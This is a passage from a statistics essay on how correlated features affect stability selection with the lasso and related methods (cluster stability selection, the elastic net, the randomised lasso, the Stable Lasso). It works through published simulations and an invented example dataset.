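Z has a coefficient of 1.5, and the variance of the outcome's predictable part is three times that of its noise. A single proxy accounts for about 1.82 of the 5.18 units of variance in the predictable part. Among the weak features, the strongest accounts for 1.00 and the weakest for 0.10. Any of the ten proxies is therefore a better first choice for prediction than any weak feature.

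In the simulations, the lasso was fitted to many halves of each data set, with λ chosen by cross-validation on the full data. In the plotted example, many of the weak features had higher selection frequencies than the proxies. Across 1,000 simulations, for most model sizes, the features that stability selection ranked highest predicted worse than the first features to enter the ordinary lasso path. Stability selection tended to choose the weak features in order of their coefficients and to leave the proxies out.

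The simulation also shows why a stable list is not necessarily a good one. Faletto and Bien used the Nogueira index to measure how well the selected sets agreed across the 1,000 data sets. Stability selection had the highest agreement at most model sizes because it ignored the proxies, and so it missed the most important cause. The other methods selected a proxy early but not always the same one, which lowered their agreement.

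The proxies are worth selecting even though they aren't causes, because Z is not available and a list without any proxy would suggest that nothing like Z matters. Faletto and Bien accept that an analyst interested only in the features that generate the outcome may not want them.

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) report a more extreme simulation in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*. With a threshold of 0.8, stability selection kept no features, and its mean squared error on new data was 17.38. Counting votes by cluster reduced the error to 9.20, and their own method, which allows for correlation more flexibly, reduced it to 0.32. Their base method penalises the number of features, whereas the lasso penalises the size of the coefficients, so vote splitting isn't peculiar to the L1 penalty. Any method that avoids redundant features is likely to cause it.

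They also give an example from breast cancer data. The activity of the gene H3F3A has a correlation of 0.974 with that of EIF5B, and the correlation between IL1RN and IAPP is 0.994. All four genes are strongly associated with patients' prognosis. A model that uses H3F3A and IL1RN shares no genes with one that uses EIF5B and IAPP, but the two make almost identical predictions. If about half of the subsamples select H3F3A and the rest select EIF5B, neither gene gets a high selection frequency.

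Vote splitting can occur even when every pairwise correlation is moderate, because one feature can still be nearly a linear combination of others. Zhang and colleagues count such features as highly correlated. An analyst who looks only for large entries in the correlation matrix can miss them.

If the model selects on average r of m interchangeable proxies on each half-sample, each proxy has an expected selection frequency of r/m. For the same r, each is therefore selected less often when there are ten proxies than when there are two. This is a concern for gene studies. In breast cancer, for example, a large share of the genes associated with survival rise and fall with cell proliferation. The genes that pass the threshold may be those with the fewest substitutes, which are not necessarily the most important.

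### A noise feature with a high frequency

Correlation can also cause the opposite error, in which stability selection keeps a noise feature because the model selects it on nearly every half of the data. This happens when the irrepresentable condition fails, as it did in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation with three correlated features. The 400 answers can be used to demonstrate the error with a yes/no outcome.

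Suppose that someone also rates each answer for thoroughness. The rating, T, goes up by the same amount for a long answer as for one that contains a check, with some random error added. After standardising,

T = (L + C + error) / √2.5

where the error has variance 0.5 and is unrelated to anything else. T is a noise feature, since it says nothing more about correctness once L and C are known. But it combines the information in both, and its correlation with correctness is 0.57, compared with 0.50 for L and 0.40 for C.

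T's average product with the residual in a model with no features is (0.25 + 0.20)/√2.5, or 0.285, so T enters before L. If the model had L and C but not T, L and C would each have an average product of λ, and T's would be 2λ/√2.5 = 1.26λ. This is more than λ, so T has to be in the model at every λ between 0 and 0.285.

A rough calculation for halves of 200 answers at λ = 0.22 gives T a selection frequency of about 99%. L is selected on fewer than a third of the halves and C on almost none, so stability selection would keep T and reject both features T is made from. At a smaller λ, L and C also enter the model, but T stays.

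More data would only make the selection of T more certain, because T leads L in the population, not just in the sample.

### Why the error bounds prevent neither error

The bounds on false selections limit only the number of noise features the analyst keeps, so they don't protect against missing relevant ones. Keeping only C satisfies any such bound, and so does keeping nothing.

Shah and Samworth do have a second result, about features that stability selection wrongly leaves out. Call a feature high-frequency if its long-run selection frequency on halves is above some value θ. For thresholds below ½,

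expected number of high-frequency features missed ≤ (1 − θ) / (1 − 2 × threshold) × expected number of high-frequency features missed on one half

This result guarantees an improvement over a single half only if the threshold is below θ/2. A proxy that shares its votes with one other has a long-run frequency of about ½, so θ must be below about ½ and the threshold below about ¼. Few analysts would set the threshold that low, and the result guarantees no improvement at the usual thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

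The limit on false selections can make vote splitting worse because it encourages short paths. In the invented data, if λ falls just below 0.179, the model selects both L and S on the 65% of halves where the disputed answers split 4–3. L's frequency rises from 70% to 95% and S's from 30% to 70%. But Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound restricts path length. With 1,000 features, a threshold of 0.6 and a bound of 1, it allows only 14 features per half. For each of ten interchangeable proxies to reach a frequency of 0.6, the model would have to select an average of six of them per half, taking six of the 14 places for one underlying cause.

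Lowering the threshold partly solves this problem, because Shah and Samworth's r-concave bound also covers thresholds below 0.5. With 1,000 features and a q of 10, a threshold of 0.30 limits the expected number of low-frequency features kept to 0.61. Two proxies with frequencies of 50% each would pass easily, and three with 33% each would probably pass, but ten with 10% each would not. However, the bound relies on the r-concavity assumption.

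Shah and Samworth's simulations suggest that the damage from correlation is often gradual. They attribute the loss of power at correlations of 0.75 or more to the long-run selection frequencies, which high correlations spread out between 0 and 1 instead of leaving most near 0 and a few near 1. Even at a correlation of 0.9, stability selection found a sizeable share of the relevant features that the ideal threshold would have found.

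The bounds fail on T for the same reasons as on feature 3 in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation. The model selects T far more often than the other noise features, and T's frequency is too high for Shah and Samworth's bound to cover it. Faletto and Bien state that this bound would apply to noise features if each had a long-run frequency no higher than q/p, the average for all features. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because T's frequency is at least as high as those of L and C, so any threshold that removes T also removes them.

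## Counting votes for groups of correlated features

L and S split the vote on the 400 answers. The simplest fix is to keep the same fits but count how often the model selects at least one of the two, rather than counting each separately. At λ = 0.19 it does so on 100% of the idealised halves, so a threshold of 0.8 now keeps "L or S" along with C.

In their original paper, Meinshausen and Bühlmann briefly mentioned counting how often the model selects at least one member of a set of functionally related features. They also mentioned a stricter count, how often it selects every member. Kirk, Lewin and Stumpf tried the first count on simulated data in the published discussion of that paper. Ordinary stability selection would have kept only one feature from each of the two correlated groups, but grouping the features let them keep every feature in both. In their reply, Meinshausen and Bühlmann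 called the proposal useful for anyone who mainly wants to know whether a group contains something interesting.

An analyst can't calculate a group's selection frequency from the frequencies of its members. If the model selects each of two features on 50% of the halves, the group's frequency is 100% when the model selects exactly one of them on every half, 75% when their selections are independent and 50% when the model always selects both or neither. The software therefore has to store the set of selected features from every half.

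### Cluster stability selection

Faletto and Bien developed the idea into a method called cluster stability selection. It works with any feature selection method, including L1-penalised logistic regression, though they tested it with the lasso.

1. Divide the features into clusters so that each feature belongs to exactly one. A feature with no near-copies is a cluster of its own. The analyst can define the clusters from knowledge of the subject or estimate them from the correlations.
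2. Draw complementary pairs of halves and fit the model on each half over a range of λ.
3. For each feature, compute the share of halves on which the model selects it at any λ in the range.
4. For each cluster, compute the share of halves on which the model selects at least one member at any λ in the range.
5. Keep the clusters whose frequency reaches the threshold, or simply the top few.
6. Replace each kept cluster by a representative, which is a weighted average of its members, and fit the final model to the representatives.

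Step 3 differs slightly from the original procedure, which takes a feature's highest frequency at any single λ. Step 3's count is never lower than this maximum, so more features can pass a given threshold, even when every cluster has one member.

The method offers three ways to average. Weighted averaging makes each member's weight proportional to its selection frequency, simple averaging gives all members the same weight, and sparse averaging puts all the weight on the member with the highest frequency. For L and S, with frequencies of 70% and 30%, they give these representatives:

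| Averaging | Weight on L | Weight on S | Log-loss with the representative alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.560 |
| Simple | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.560 |
| Sparse | 1 | 0 | 0.562 |

A model with separate coefficients for L and S also has a log-loss of 0.560, so using one coefficient for the pair does not meaningfully increase the loss.

Averaging helps more when the members of a group are noisy measurements of the same unobserved quantity, because their errors partly cancel. Faletto and Bien show that if the errors are independent, the best weight for each measurement is inversely proportional to its error variance. If each measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with the unobserved quantity, it captures 81% of that quantity's variance, and by their formula the average of ten such measurements captures about 98%.

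### What the error bound covers

The bound is Shah and Samworth's with clusters in place of features. Call a cluster low-frequency if its long-run selection frequency is at most θ. For thresholds above 0.5, the expected number of low-frequency clusters kept is at most θ / (2 × threshold − 1) times the expected number selected on one half of the data. The proof is the same, with "the model selects a member of the cluster" replacing "the model selects the feature". The bound holds for any division of the features into clusters, including a random one, so a good bound is no evidence that the clusters make sense. Nor does it identify which members of a kept cluster are relevant.

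Clustering weakens the bound because the selections are spread over fewer units. Suppose 1,000 features form 100 clusters, and the model selects 10 features on each half, each from a different cluster. With a threshold of 0.9 and θ set to the average frequency, the bound is 0.125 false selections for features and 1.25 for clusters. Saveliev and colleagues, whose SeqMaestro program computes the bound both ways, warn that it can exceed the number of candidates when there are about ten. For example, if the model selects 5 of 10 clusters and the threshold is 0.6, the bound is 12.5 false selections.

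Large clusters also collect more votes simply because they contain more features. In the earlier example with 1,000 noise features, each path selected about 26 of them, so a typical noise feature appeared on 2.6% of the halves. If an analyst put 50 of them in one cluster and their selections were independent, the model would select at least one on about 73% of the halves. A threshold of 0.6 would usually keep that cluster, and this would not count as an error under the bound because 73% is far above the average frequency. The features in real clusters are correlated and behave more like a handful of separate ones, so the effect is smaller. It is still worth comparing a large cluster with one of the same size and correlations that is unrelated to the outcome.

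### Results in simulations and on flowering times

Faletto and Bien reused their simulation with ten proxies, ten weak features and 80 noise features, and gave the method the correct clusters. They compared sparse averaging with the lasso, ordinary stability selection and the protolasso. The protolasso keeps only the feature in each cluster most strongly correlated with the outcome, then fits the lasso to the features it kept. They scored the predictions on 10,000 new observations.

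Sparse averaging predicted better than the lasso and much better than ordinary stability selection. Its advantage over the protolasso was modest but statistically significant, both in prediction and in how well the selected sets agreed across simulations. For models of 10 and 11 features, it also overtook ordinary stability selection in agreement. The protolasso uses the clusters without resampling and came close to sparse averaging, so most of the gain seems to come from knowing the clusters.

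The method identified a single best cluster in only 2 of the 1,000 simulations. In most of the others, the proxies and the strongest weak feature tied with selection proportions of 100%. Faletto and Bien attribute this to the λ chosen by cross-validation, which selects too many features. A cluster reaches 100% sooner than any of its members, so an analyst who wants a ranking needs a larger λ than usual.

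Simple averaging did better than sparse averaging in both prediction and agreement. It also beat the cluster representative lasso, which averages each cluster first and then fits the lasso to the averages. Faletto and Bien concede that this comparison gives averaging an "unfair advantage", because a representative counts as one feature but requires ten measurements. The design limited the gain from averaging. Each pair of proxies had a correlation of 0.9, rather than the 0.81 that independent errors would give, so the proxies shared some of their error. The average of all ten therefore captures 89% of the unobserved quantity's variance, whereas with independent errors it would capture 98%.

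Another simulation had five good proxies, whose correlation with the unobserved quantity was 0.9, and ten poor ones, whose correlation was 0.5. Weighted averaging predicted best. If the errors are independent, a good proxy should get about 13 times the weight of a poor one, and selection frequencies seem to come closer to this ratio than equal weights do.

The real data came from a genome-wide association study of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant. The features were 1,000 genetic variants in 1,058 plant lines, and the outcome was the logarithm of flowering time at 10 °C. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so they form clusters. Faletto and Bien split the lines at random 100 times, each time using 423 to select features, 423 to fit the coefficients and 212 to test the predictions. They tried models of 1 to 100 features.

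Weighted averaging gave the best predictions, and the other two versions were close behind. At the model sizes that predicted best, roughly 20 to 35, weighted and simple averaging also had the highest agreement between splits. The cluster representative lasso had higher agreement in its three smallest models but predicted less well. Nobody knows which of these genetic variants affect flowering, so the study provides evidence only about prediction and stability.

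### Who draws the clusters, and where

In the simulations, the method was given the correct clusters. *A Stable Lasso* (2025), which proposes a change to the lasso itself, objects that group-based approaches typically need to know the grouping in advance. In practice, an analyst usually has to estimate the grouping.

For the plant data, Faletto and Bien defined the distance between two variants as one minus the absolute value of their correlation. They used single linkage with a cut-off of 0.5, so a feature joins a cluster if it is within that distance of any one member. This rule can group long chains of features. Suppose each variant on a chromosome has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each step. Eleven variants in a row then form one cluster, although the first and last have a correlation of only 0.11. Complete linkage requires a new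 member to be close to every existing member, which stops a long chain from forming one cluster but splits it at arbitrary places.

T, the thoroughness rating made from L, C and random error, shows how much the rule can matter. T is a noise feature, but its correlation is 0.63 with L, 0.63 with C and 0.59 with S, and at λ = 0.22 the model selects it on nearly every half and L and C much less often. With a threshold of 0.8, the same fits give these results:

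| Rule for joining a cluster | Clusters | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.95 | L; S; C; T | T |
| Correlation above 0.7 | L and S; C; T | T |
| Correlation above 0.5 with every member | L and S; C and T | C and T |
| Correlation above 0.5 with any member | L, S, C and T | L, S, C and T |

Length and checks are unrelated, and each matters in its own right. The third row alone could suggest that checks matter and length does not, and the fourth row puts the two in one cluster.

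Faletto and Bien suggest that weighted or sparse averaging can remove irrelevant features from a cluster that is too broad. Weighted averaging did give some variants in the plant data a weight of zero. But these methods remove irrelevant features only if the model rarely selects them. In the fourth row, the noise feature T has by far the highest frequency, so weighted averaging gives it most of the weight, and sparse averaging keeps only T and discards L, S and C.

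Clustering by absolute correlation groups a feature with its near-opposite, such as the share of right answers with the share of wrong answers. A simple average of the two is close to constant, so the analyst has to reverse the sign of one before averaging.

I would define the clusters before looking at the outcome, and prefer clusters that describe something recognisable, such as "measures of length", to clusters that exist only because of a cut-off. The bound applies to clusters fixed in advance, so it may not hold if an analyst tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the most appealing list. Reporting the list at two or three cut-offs takes little extra computation, because the fits don't have to be repeated.

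### Replacing clusters with a sliding scale

Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed clusters by giving partial credit. For each half, they use all of the observations to calculate the share of feature j's variance that an ordinary regression on the selected features explains. The stability of feature j is the average of this share over the halves. A selected feature gets full credit, and a feature unrelated to everything selected gets none. If no features are correlated, a feature's stability equals its selection frequency.

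L and S have a correlation of 0.93, so each explains 0.93², or about 86.5%, of the other's variance. L scores 1 on the 70% of halves where the model selects it and 0.865 on the rest, which averages 0.96. S averages 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.865, or 0.91. C averages 1. All three pass a threshold of 0.8.

Keeping all three would be redundant, so the method also scores sets of features. For each set, it finds the weighted sum of the set's features that the selected features reproduce worst, and takes the stability of that sum as the stability of the set.

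| Set | Stability | Stable at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| L and C | 0.96 | yes |
| S and C | 0.91 | yes |
| L and S | 0.03 | no |

L and S score badly together because the model never selects both on the same half of the data. The weighted sum of L and S that the selected features reproduce worst is close to L minus S, and neither feature alone predicts that difference well. Feature subspace stability selection starts with an empty set and adds features as long as the set remains stable. It repeats this with different random choices to find other sets. Here it would return two sets, "L and C" and "S and C", which I think is the most honest answer to which features matter in these data.

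The subspace method can also handle a feature that is nearly the sum of several others. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, 12 of 82 features were relevant. Eight of them each had two near-copies, and the other four formed two pairs. Each pair was in a block of four with two noise features, one close to the pair's sum and one close to its difference. Any two features from a block carry nearly the same information as any other two, but the correlation between a relevant feature and the sum is only 0.70, too low to meet the clustering cut-off they used. With a threshold of 0.8, cluster stability selection kept 8 features and had a prediction error of 9.20, while the subspace method kept 12 and had an error of 0.32. The difference in the number of features kept explains much of the gap in error.

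A harder simulation gave a less dramatic result. It had 200 features, 12 of them with strong effects and five with weak ones, and the researchers chose the best path length for each method. They ran it both with best-subset selection, which limits the number of features instead of penalising their coefficients, and with the lasso. These are averages over 500 runs, with partial credit for near-copies:

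| Method | Best subset: true positives | Best subset: false positives | Best subset: error | Lasso: true positives | Lasso: false positives | Lasso: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fit | 12.10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 12.80 | 4.52 | 0.19 |
| Stability selection | 9.90 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 12.24 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| Cluster stability selection | 11.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 12.22 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Subspace method | 11.51 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 12.30 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

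With best-subset selection, ordinary stability selection loses about two true positives because of vote splitting, and the subspace method recovers most of them. With the lasso, the three resampling methods perform almost the same, probably because the lasso could select up to 41 features on each half, enough to include several members of a cluster. Anyone using an L1 penalty with long paths may therefore gain little from either fix. The simulation above that showed a dramatic effect also used best-subset selection.

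Zhang and colleagues used data from 189 breast tumours to predict the activity of the gene ESR1 from 1,111 measurements of gene activity. Ordinary stability selection rarely kept any features, while the subspace method kept a reasonable number of genes and predicted well. The test set had only 30 tumours, so the comparison is rough. The subspace method then returned 50 different lists of three to six genes, all with stabilities between 0.70, the threshold, and 0.75. The gene S100A14 appears in 16 of them. The lists show how interchangeable the genes are, but 50 lists are too many for a short explanation.

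The method's bound on false positives is of little practical use when features are similar but not nearly identical. One term in the bound grows with the number of features and with the differences between near-copies. With 1,000 features and a threshold of 0.9, that term alone exceeds 1 unless each copy has a correlation of at least 0.9999 with its original. The correlation between L and S is far lower.

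The stability measure uses only the features and the selected sets, so it works unchanged for yes/no outcomes with L1-penalised logistic regression. It does not help with T, because the model wrongly selects T on nearly every half and changing how votes are counted can't correct that. On halves where the model selects T alone, L gets a credit of 0.63², or 0.4. Leaving S aside, L's stability is at most about 0.6, while T's is close to 1.

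### What "one of these five" tells a reader

Suppose a cluster of five features has a frequency of 98%. The model then selects at least one of them on nearly every half of the data, and the analyst can't drop all five without losing accuracy. The frequency doesn't show how many of the five matter. In Kirk, Lewin and Stumpf's simulation, features 3, 4 and 5 each had their own effect on the outcome, so "at least one of these three matters" was true but understated the result. One relevant feature and two near-copies with no effect of their own could have given the same frequency.

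The group frequency is enough for some purposes. Someone who only wants predictions can measure whichever member of the group is cheapest to measure, as long as the features remain correlated in the same way. A geneticist whose cluster is a stretch of chromosome knows which region to study next. The group frequency is less helpful to someone deciding whether to ask a language model for longer answers or for more steps, because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

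Separating the members of the group requires answers on which they disagree. Correctness matched L in 8 of the 14 answers where L and S differed. If the true rate were 57%, about 200 such answers would be needed to put it two standard errors from 50%. Such answers make up 3.5% of the data, so random sampling would require about 5,600 answers. Deliberately collecting long answers with few steps and short answers with many steps would require far fewer.

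## Changing the penalty or the data to keep correlated features together

Unlike counting votes by cluster, these methods change each fit by altering either the penalty or the features. They aim to select a similar set of features from every half of the data.

### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie introduced the elastic net in 2005. It adds a squared (L2) term to the L1 penalty, so for logistic regression the coefficients minimise

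average log-loss + λ₁ ( |β₁| + … + |βₖ| ) + (λ₂/2) ( β₁² + … + βₖ² )

Most software takes a single λ and a mixing parameter, the L1 term's share of the penalty, which ranges from 0 (ridge regression) to 1 (the pure L1 penalty).

Let gⱼ again be the average product of feature j and the residual. A feature stays out of the model as long as gⱼ lies between −λ₁ and λ₁, so the elastic net still sets coefficients to exactly zero. For a feature with a positive coefficient, the condition at the minimum is now gⱼ = λ₁ + λ₂βⱼ, which gives

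βⱼ = (gⱼ − λ₁) / λ₂

Exact duplicates have the same g, so they get the same coefficient, whichever column comes first. For two different features with positive coefficients, the gap between the coefficients is (gᵢ − gⱼ)/λ₂. The numerator is the average product of xᵢ − xⱼ and the residual. If the features are standardised and have correlation ρ, the average square of xᵢ − xⱼ is 2(1 − ρ), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

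| βᵢ − βⱼ | ≤ r √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where r is the root-mean-square residual. Zou and Hastie proved a bound of this form for linear regression, with the size of the outcome values in place of r.

These are the coefficients of L and S in the 400 invented answers, with C left out:

| λ₁ | L1 penalty only: L | L1 penalty only: S | With λ₂ = 0.10: L | With λ₂ = 0.10: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
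| 0.15 | 0.349 | 0.061 | 0.190 | 0.147 |
| 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.172 | 0.279 | 0.237 |
| 0.05 | 0.579 | 0.291 | 0.372 | 0.329 |

The gap between L and S shrinks from 0.288 to 0.043. The bound allows a gap of about 1.7 here, so it is very loose unless the features are almost identical or λ₂ is large.

The L2 term also largely fixes the vote splitting in this example. In the idealised halves of 200 answers, with λ₁ = 0.19 and λ₂ = 0.10, the model now drops S only on halves where correctness matches L in at least 6 of the 7 disputed answers. S's selection frequency rises from 30% to 95% and L's from 70% to nearly 100%, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps L, S and C.

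The elastic net does not keep out T, the thoroughness rating made from L, C and random error. If the model has L and C but not T, T's average product with the residual is (g_L + g_C)/√2.5. With the L1 penalty alone this is 1.26λ₁, which exceeds the λ₁ needed for T to enter, and the L2 term raises g_L and g_C further. The elastic net can even select a noise feature that the lasso excludes. In the linear simulation with features 1, 2 and 3, the lasso keeps feature 3 out at every λ when ρ is 0.4. With the elastic net at λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.4, feature 3 enters because its average product with the residual is 0.46, which is above λ₁.

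### Results with the elastic net

In the discussion published with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's paper, Kirk, Lewin and Stumpf suggested combining the elastic net with stability selection. They reran one of their simulated data sets, a linear regression with two groups of correlated relevant features, using a mixing parameter of 0.2. Every feature in both groups now had a high selection frequency, and they didn't have to define the groups beforehand. Kirk, Witkover and colleagues (2013) studied the elastic net for logistic regression in *Balancing the robustness and predictive performance of biomarkers*. They argued that stability "is not by itself a useful objective" and combined it with measures of predictive performance.

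In *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, Okyere and Nyanney (2026) compared three penalties on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, where the outcome is whether a tumour is malignant. The 30 features are ten characteristics of cell nuclei, each recorded as a mean, a standard error and a worst value, so many of them are strongly correlated. They tuned each penalty by cross-validation on 80% of the tumours, then refitted the models at those settings on 1,000 bootstrap samples. They called a feature stable if its selection frequency was at least 0.70. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

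| Penalty | Stable features, of 30 | Errors on 115 test tumours | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not measured | 4 | 0.043 |
| Ridge | 30 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Lasso | 9 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Elastic net | 22 | 1 | 0.012 |

The elastic net's 22 features include all nine of the lasso's. The radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus carry nearly the same information. Among both the worst values and the standard errors, the lasso selects only the radius of these three, while the elastic net selects them all. Among the means, though, the elastic net selects the area but neither the radius nor the perimeter, so it doesn't always keep correlated features together.

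Okyere and Nyanney conclude that the elastic net gives the best balance of sparsity, stability and interpretability, but the evidence for this is thin. Its list of 22 features out of 30 is hardly sparse, and ridge regression has 30 stable features only because it never drops any. Selection frequencies also rise whenever a penalty lets more features in. Okyere and Nyanney tuned each penalty separately, without the correction for the number of selected features that the Nogueira index makes, so their experiment can't separate the effect of grouping correlated features from that of a weaker L1 term. The three penalised models each made one error on the test tumours, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the longer list.

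### The randomised lasso

Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed the randomised lasso for noise features such as T, which the model selects on nearly every half. In each fit, it draws a random number Wⱼ for every feature and uses the penalty

λ ( |β₁|/W₁ + … + |βₖ|/Wₖ )

In the simplest version, Wⱼ is either 1 or a fixed value below 1, which they call the weakness. With a weakness of 0.5, some features get the penalty λ and the others get 2λ. They recommend a weakness between 0.2 and 0.8. Any lasso program can fit the model, because dividing a feature's penalty by Wⱼ has the same effect on selection as multiplying the feature by Wⱼ. A single fit is useless by itself, and the method works only by measuring how often each feature is selected over many fits.

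In the example with T, suppose the weakness is 0.5 and each feature is equally likely to get either penalty. At the minimum, each selected feature's average product with the residual equals its own penalty. If the model has L and C but not T, T's average product is therefore the sum of L's and C's penalties, divided by √2.5. T stays out if this is below its own penalty.

| Penalties on L and C | T's average product | If T's penalty is λ | If T's penalty is 2λ |
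|---|---|---|---|
| λ and λ | 1.26λ | T enters | T stays out |
| λ and 2λ, either way round | 1.90λ | T enters | T stays out |
| 2λ and 2λ | 2.53λ | T enters | T enters |

The model leaves T out in three of the eight equally likely combinations of penalties. In a large sample with a small λ, it selects L and C in every fit but T in 63% of them, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps just the two relevant features. Without the random penalties, it would select all three every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the same pattern in a simulation where a noise feature was correlated with two relevant ones. The relevant features' selection frequencies stayed close to 1, and the noise feature's frequency dropped well below them.

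However, the random penalties make vote splitting worse. If λ is 0.05 and only S's penalty is doubled, the model leaves S out on every idealised half, because L carries nearly all of S's information. The reverse happens when only L's penalty is doubled. Each case makes up a quarter of the fits, so neither feature can have a selection frequency above 75%. With ten features as closely correlated as these, the limit would be about 50%.

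On the riboflavin data, the randomised lasso with a weakness of 0.2 ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one, but the ordinary stability path did not. However, Ahmed and Richardson's regression suggests that a good method need not find all six. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's wider simulations, which included logistic regression, the extra randomness helped mainly when many features violated the irrepresentable condition.

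### What the second theorem requires

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's second theorem proves that, for linear regression with normally distributed noise, stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails. With high probability, it selects no noise features and every relevant feature whose coefficient is large enough. The result holds for any λ above a certain minimum, so choosing too large a λ loses relevant features but doesn't add noise features.

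In place of the irrepresentable condition, the theorem limits collinearity. Let s be the number of relevant features. Consider weighted sums of up to Cs² features, where the squared weights add up to 1 and each feature is scaled to have length 1. If φ_max is the greatest length such a sum can have and φ_min the smallest, the condition is

φ_max / φ_min^(3/2) < √C / κ

for some C above 1 and some κ of at least 9. Exact duplicates violate it, because their difference has length zero.

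The constants in this condition mean that the theorem needs a very large sample. The left-hand side is at least 1, so C has to be above 81. The theorem also assumes at least seven relevant features, which makes Cs² at least about 4,000. When a set has more features than there are observations, φ_min is zero, so the theorem needs at least about 4,000 observations even if the features are uncorrelated. With two features as strongly correlated as L and S, it needs more than 400,000.

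The proof relies on fits in which a noise feature gets the raised penalty and no other feature in the model does. The noise feature then stays out, while relevant features with large coefficients get in whatever the penalties are. With 4,000 features in the model, fewer than 1 in 10,000 fits meet this condition, so the guarantee applies only to thresholds above 0.9999. The theorem also requires a weakness below 0.014, far from the recommended range. It therefore proves that random penalties can separate relevant features from noise features, but the gap it guarantees is too small to measure with 100 fits. The gaps in the simulations were much larger.

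In the discussion, Sylvia Richardson pointed out that analysts can't compute the theorem's threshold or its limit on the coefficients. She added that the selection frequencies on the riboflavin data clearly changed with the weakness, so the threshold should change with it too. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had said that relevant features stand out on the plots, but neither their paper nor their reply gives a rule for judging this. Methods that set the threshold from the data, such as Stabl by Hédou and colleagues, are one way to provide one.

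Alexandre Tsybakov asked why one should prefer the randomised lasso to the simpler thresholded lasso, which fits the lasso once and drops the features with small coefficients. The thresholded lasso finds the right features under a weaker condition on collinearity. It also needs the relevant coefficients to exceed only a multiple of √s, where s is the number of relevant features, compared with a multiple of s^(3/2) for the randomised lasso. With nine relevant features, that is 3 against 27, apart from the constants. Meinshausen and Bühlmann attributed the difference to the difficulty of analysing random penalties and subsampling, rather than to the methods themselves. They may be right, but they offered no proof. Their better argument is that two-stage methods require the analyst to choose several settings with little guidance, although the randomised lasso also has several settings.

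### Ranking the features first: the Stable Lasso

Random penalties treat L and S alike. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller do the opposite in *A Stable Lasso* and settle the contest between them in advance. They rank all the features on the full data, using a version of ridge regression that takes correlations into account, and then fit a lasso with the penalty

λ ( w₁|β₁| + … + wₖ|βₖ| ), where wⱼ = 1 − 1/rankⱼ

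The feature ranked first has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, the third two thirds and the tenth nine tenths. The same weights apply to every half of the data.

Suppose the ranking is C, L, S, which is also the order of the unpenalised coefficients by size. With the same weights and λ = 0.19, logistic regression selects L on every idealised half and S on almost none. This removes the instability, but the ranking still depends on the 14 disputed answers, so with a slightly different sample the model would have selected S just as consistently. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller acknowledge that fixed weights can make the selection of irrelevant features more stable, and that accuracy depends on the ranking.

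The Stable Lasso was tested on simulated linear regressions with 100 observations and 1,000 features. The features formed five groups of 200, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.99 within each group and one relevant feature per group. The Stable Lasso had a median Nogueira stability index of 0.75, and the ordinary lasso had the lowest of the methods compared. The Stable Lasso also had the best accuracy in this comparison at every threshold, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of kept features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are kept. The adaptive lasso, which sets each feature's penalty from a first lasso fit, was more stable than the Stable Lasso but had very poor accuracy.

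The same experiments included a version of the randomised lasso. Drawing new random penalties for each half-sample, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann intended, gave very poor results, so Nouraie, Zhu and Muller drew one set and used it for every half-sample. Reusing the penalties removes the mechanism that keeps noise features out, so the comparison is not a fair test of the original method. The poor results with new penalties are still informative, because with 200 highly correlated features in a group, raising the penalty on the relevant one usually makes the lasso select another from the group instead.

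On real data from 60 mice and 22,575 genes, the ordinary lasso's stability index never exceeded 0.054, while the Stable Lasso's reached 0.85. The Stable Lasso kept two genes, both reported in earlier studies, with selection frequencies of 1 and 0.88. The increase in the index is partly a result of the method's design. The top-ranked gene has no penalty, so the model selects it in every half-sample, and a λ large enough to remove all the other genes would give a perfect index of 1. The index also doesn't measure whether a new group of mice would produce the same ranking.

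### Decorrelating the features

In related work, Nouraie and colleagues change the features instead of the penalty. They rank the features in the same way and then apply the Gram–Schmidt process in that order. The process leaves the first feature unchanged. For each later feature, it subtracts the part that a linear regression on the earlier features predicts, then rescales the remainder. Nouraie and colleagues then run stability selection with the lasso on the new features, which are uncorrelated.

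If L comes before S, S is replaced by (S − 0.93L)/0.37. This is about ±0.19 on the 386 answers where L and S agree and about ±5.25 on the 14 where they differ, so the new feature mainly marks the answers where they differ. It would enter a logistic regression only once λ falls to about 0.03, compared with 0.245 for S itself. If the model selected this feature, reporting that "the number of steps matters" would be misleading.

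Nouraie and colleagues prove that the irrepresentable condition holds for the new features from Gram–Schmidt if every relevant feature comes before the noise features correlated with it. The condition holds because this order leaves the remainder of each noise feature uncorrelated with the relevant features. If a noise feature comes before the relevant features, it keeps the information it shares with them, so a good ranking is essential. In one simulation where the relevant feature came last in each group, Gram–Schmidt without the ranking made the selection more stable, but the F1 score was zero at every threshold.

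The proof also assumes that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. This assumption fails whenever there are more features than observations, as in the main simulations, which had 500 features and 50 observations. There, the process leaves no remainder after about 50 features. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the setting where it is most needed.

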